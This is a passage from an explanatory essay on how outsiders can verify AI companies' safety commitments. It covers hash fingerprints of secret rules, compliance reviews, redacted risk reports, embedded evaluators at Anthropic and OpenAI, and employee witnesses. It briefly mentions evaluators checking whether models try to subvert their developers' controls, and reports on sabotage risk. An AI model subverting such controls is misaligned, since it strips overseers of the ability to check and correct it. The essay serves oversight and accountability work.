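| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they may disclose it | Only as far as the company lets them publish | Often, including for models the company uses only internally |
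| Staff | Yes, if someone talks | From memory or leaked documents | Only for events they saw |

### Fingerprinting a secret promise

Suppose a company has an internal rule to hold back any model that scores above 20% on test X, and it doesn't want competitors to read the rule. It can still fix the wording today in a way that outsiders can check next year, by using a hash function. This is a public recipe for turning a text of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. Even a tiny edit to the text produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to write two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

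1. The company writes the rule in a file and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the file through the hash function to get the fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't alter later, such as a newspaper, so that everyone knows the date.
4. When secrecy no longer matters, it publishes the whole file, including the random characters.
5. Anyone can run the file through the same function. If the result matches the old fingerprint, the company hasn't changed a comma since that date.

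The random characters stop people from guessing the commitment. Without them, a competitor that had guessed all the wording except the threshold could fingerprint all 101 versions, one for each whole-number percentage from 0% to 100%, and see which one matched.

The method also depends on a secure hash function. In 2017, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute made two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under an older function, SHA-1. A company that could do this might prepare a strict policy and a lax one, publish the fingerprint they share, and decide later which to reveal.

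A match between the revealed text and the fingerprint proves that the company had that text on the date it posted the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the rule was ever in force or that anyone followed it, and it can't rule out other versions. A company could fingerprint ten rules, with thresholds from 5% to 50%, and post the fingerprints in ten obscure places. It could later reveal whichever rule its model satisfied, or stay silent if the model broke them all.

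Most of these tricks would fail if the company accepted some conditions in advance. It could put every fingerprint on one numbered list, state which subject each one covers, and promise to reveal each text by a set date. Outsiders could then ignore any fingerprint that wasn't on the list and treat an overdue text as a bad sign. A fixed date would also give a secret promise something like an audience cost, because executives would know that people would eventually compare the text with what the company did. The parties to a confidential agreement could fingerprint it too, so neither could later produce a doctored copy.

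### Reviewing whether a company followed its policy

Someone still has to check the company's conduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside party could do this. The reviewer checks whether the company did what its framework requires. A separate adequacy review assesses whether the framework itself is any good, so a company with lax rules could pass a compliance review every year.

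The evidence a reviewer sees makes a big difference. Homewood and colleagues distinguish four kinds, which for test X might look like this:

- Structural: an organization chart that shows who is responsible for the test.
- Procedural: an internal report on how the team ran it.
- Operational: interviews with the people who ran it.
- Technical: the code and logs that record the score.

A reviewer who stops at the organization chart learns only that running the test was somebody's job.

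In the least demanding version of the review, a Big Four accounting firm looks at structural evidence. The company acknowledges that a review took place but doesn't delay any action, whatever the result. The public would learn almost nothing from this review. In the most thorough version, an accounting firm and technical experts examine all four kinds of evidence every year. The company publishes a summary, gives key stakeholders the details in private, and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

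Reviews may improve compliance even if the public never reads them. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. But employees may also censor themselves, and reviewers can leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models.

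A company normally chooses and pays its own reviewer, which gives the reviewer a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors instead, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could copy this fairly easily by paying into a common fund that picks the reviewers.

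By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews. Many of the procedures that Anthropic's annual review covers leave a dated record, which should make the reviewer's job easier. For example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must approve each Risk Report and then promptly send it to the board. A reviewer could check this using emails and a calendar.

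### Checking what a company has redacted

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds. Anthropic's policy requires at least one outside reviewer to read the full version if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are significant. Redactions are significant if people who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions meet that standard. The 200 or more employees who have read the full report are in a position to object.

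Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments cover the strength of the report's reasoning, whether the stated reasons justify the redactions, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with Anthropic. Reviewers can't reveal confidential information, but they may publish concerns about the report or about how Anthropic treated them. The people who do the review, and their bosses, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or be related to, dating or living with anyone who works there. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

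Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, so the next Risk Report, due by February, may be the first to require this process. The earlier reviews were voluntary. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

METR (2026) publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May 2026, judging that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR then revised its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with a list of the differences. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that the public couldn't read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's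 answers to more than two dozen questions.

Someone who has read the private version of a report can correct the public one, as METR did when it objected that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration of its research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic added in the private version that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. Nobody could have spotted this difference from the public text, but METR's correction came nearly three months after the report.

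On the same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of work, about 15 interviews and access to internal performance data (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could publish a table showing which important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss.

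Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The public therefore got METR's verdict without most of the evidence, which is still much better than having only Anthropic's verdict.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can watch decisions as people make them, while a reviewer who arrives afterward depends on the records the company kept. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Companies often use models internally long before releasing them, and customers can't see that use. Some risks also depend on the company's own practices,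 such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators who would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's models and how it trains them. He cited bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and these examiners have a legal right to see the books and can't be sent away by the bank.

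Even inspectors with legal powers can find a problem, keep it private and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The warnings were confidential, so depositors couldn't react to them. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff hadn't done enough to get the problems fixed.

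AI evaluators don't have those powers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

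Gyges wrote this before METR's November reports. Friendship evidently didn't stop METR from contradicting Anthropic in them on a point the company must have cared about. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that wants to come back has a reason to be tactful. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the exercise, and that participants could leave quietly. If another company had left after seeing its results, readers might never have known. Amodei has since proposed a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, which could stop companies from revoking their access.

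Anthropic's program began on October 15. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

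There is no settled way to fund outside evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and credit to run them, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that build it.

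OpenAI's terms are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check the company's own alignment tests, and states that the access is not "employee-like".

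| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past results | OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing about models used only internally may appear |

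The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because those are the models outsiders know least about. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team and decides on any request for more access. However, Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

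METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study the inside of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and points out that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI could reply that this is only a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early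 2027. Critics could compare the program with the pledge within days because Altman had made the pledge publicly and the evaluators had published their terms. If he had made it privately to Amodei, nobody else could have pointed out the gap.

At Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX, the outside auditors that the accord requires may get far less access than embedded evaluators.

### Staff as witnesses

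Employees are already inside and don't need an invitation. Suppose each person who knows about a secret rule has a 1% chance of telling outsiders if the company breaks it, and they all decide independently. With *n* people, the chance that at least one speaks up is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows about a private rule has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 5% when five executives know the rule and about 87% when 200 employees do. A company can therefore make a private rule more credible to outsiders by telling more of its staff.

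The result depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance that each person speaks. If that chance is only 0.1%, 200 employees give an 18% chance of exposure, and it would take about 2,000 employees to bring it back to 86%. Anthropic cut the readership of its unredacted Risk Reports in July 2026, which was a reasonable security measure but may also have removed many potential witnesses.

Real employees don't decide independently either. They own shares in the same company, admire the same leaders, and may each assume somebody else will speak up. The company's choice of employees also matters, because 200 managers with large shareholdings would be a weaker check than 200 researchers from different teams.

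A useful witness has to know the rule and also be able to see whether the company follows it. An engineer may know that the company holds back models that fail test X but never see a score. The people most likely to notice a breach are those who run the test and those who approve the release, and there may be only a dozen of them even if the whole company knows the rule. Having several witnesses also helps outsiders decide whom to believe. When only one former employee had described Microsoft's unreviewed Bing test, the company could deny it for a while.

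Anthropic's policy lets staff report a breach to more than one person, and a board member must be among the options if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the reporting channel mostly informs the board. If an investigation confirms a breach that poses a serious safety risk, Anthropic "may" tell the public. California's law protects some employees who report to the state, but not those who go to a journalist.

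Employees can also tell an embedded evaluator what they know. At OpenAI, however, Apollo Research can't publish what employees say unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Evaluators could still use an employee's tip to decide what to investigate.

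### Testing a vague promise and a precise one

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anyone can read this promise on the company's website, but outsiders have no way to establish whether OpenAI is keeping it, because they don't know what would count as a breach. A compliance reviewer could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group met and made a recommendation. An embedded evaluator could read the minutes and interview everyone who attended, but two competent evaluators with the same evidence could still disagree about whether the remaining risk was small enough.

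Other frameworks have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

By contrast, Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research is quite precise. The company called the wait an experiment, so it may be more of a plan than a promise, but it is still a useful example. Outsiders can read the plan and know roughly what would breach it, but they can't see a breach, because a researcher who starts using a new model on day three leaves no trace outside the company.

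An embedded evaluator could check whether the commitment was kept by comparing two dates, the day the model was ready and the day a capabilities team first used it. The evaluator could then publish a yes or no without revealing anything about the model. Brinsa notes that METR's assessment already relied on a similar record, the day each model became available to most employees. People would still disagree about some details, such as whether the 14 days start when training ends or when testing ends, and whether a safety project that also improves the model counts as capabilities research. Anthropic could settle most of these disagreements by adding a few definitions.

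An evaluator could check whether the company followed the precise rule even if the rule were secret. The company could publish a fingerprint of the rule's text, and an evaluator who had read the text could confirm each quarter that the company had followed the rule matching that fingerprint. Outsiders would know that the company was keeping a particular rule, and they could judge how demanding it was once the company revealed the text. If the company had secretly promised to keep risks "sufficiently minimized", the same procedure would prove only that it had once written those words.
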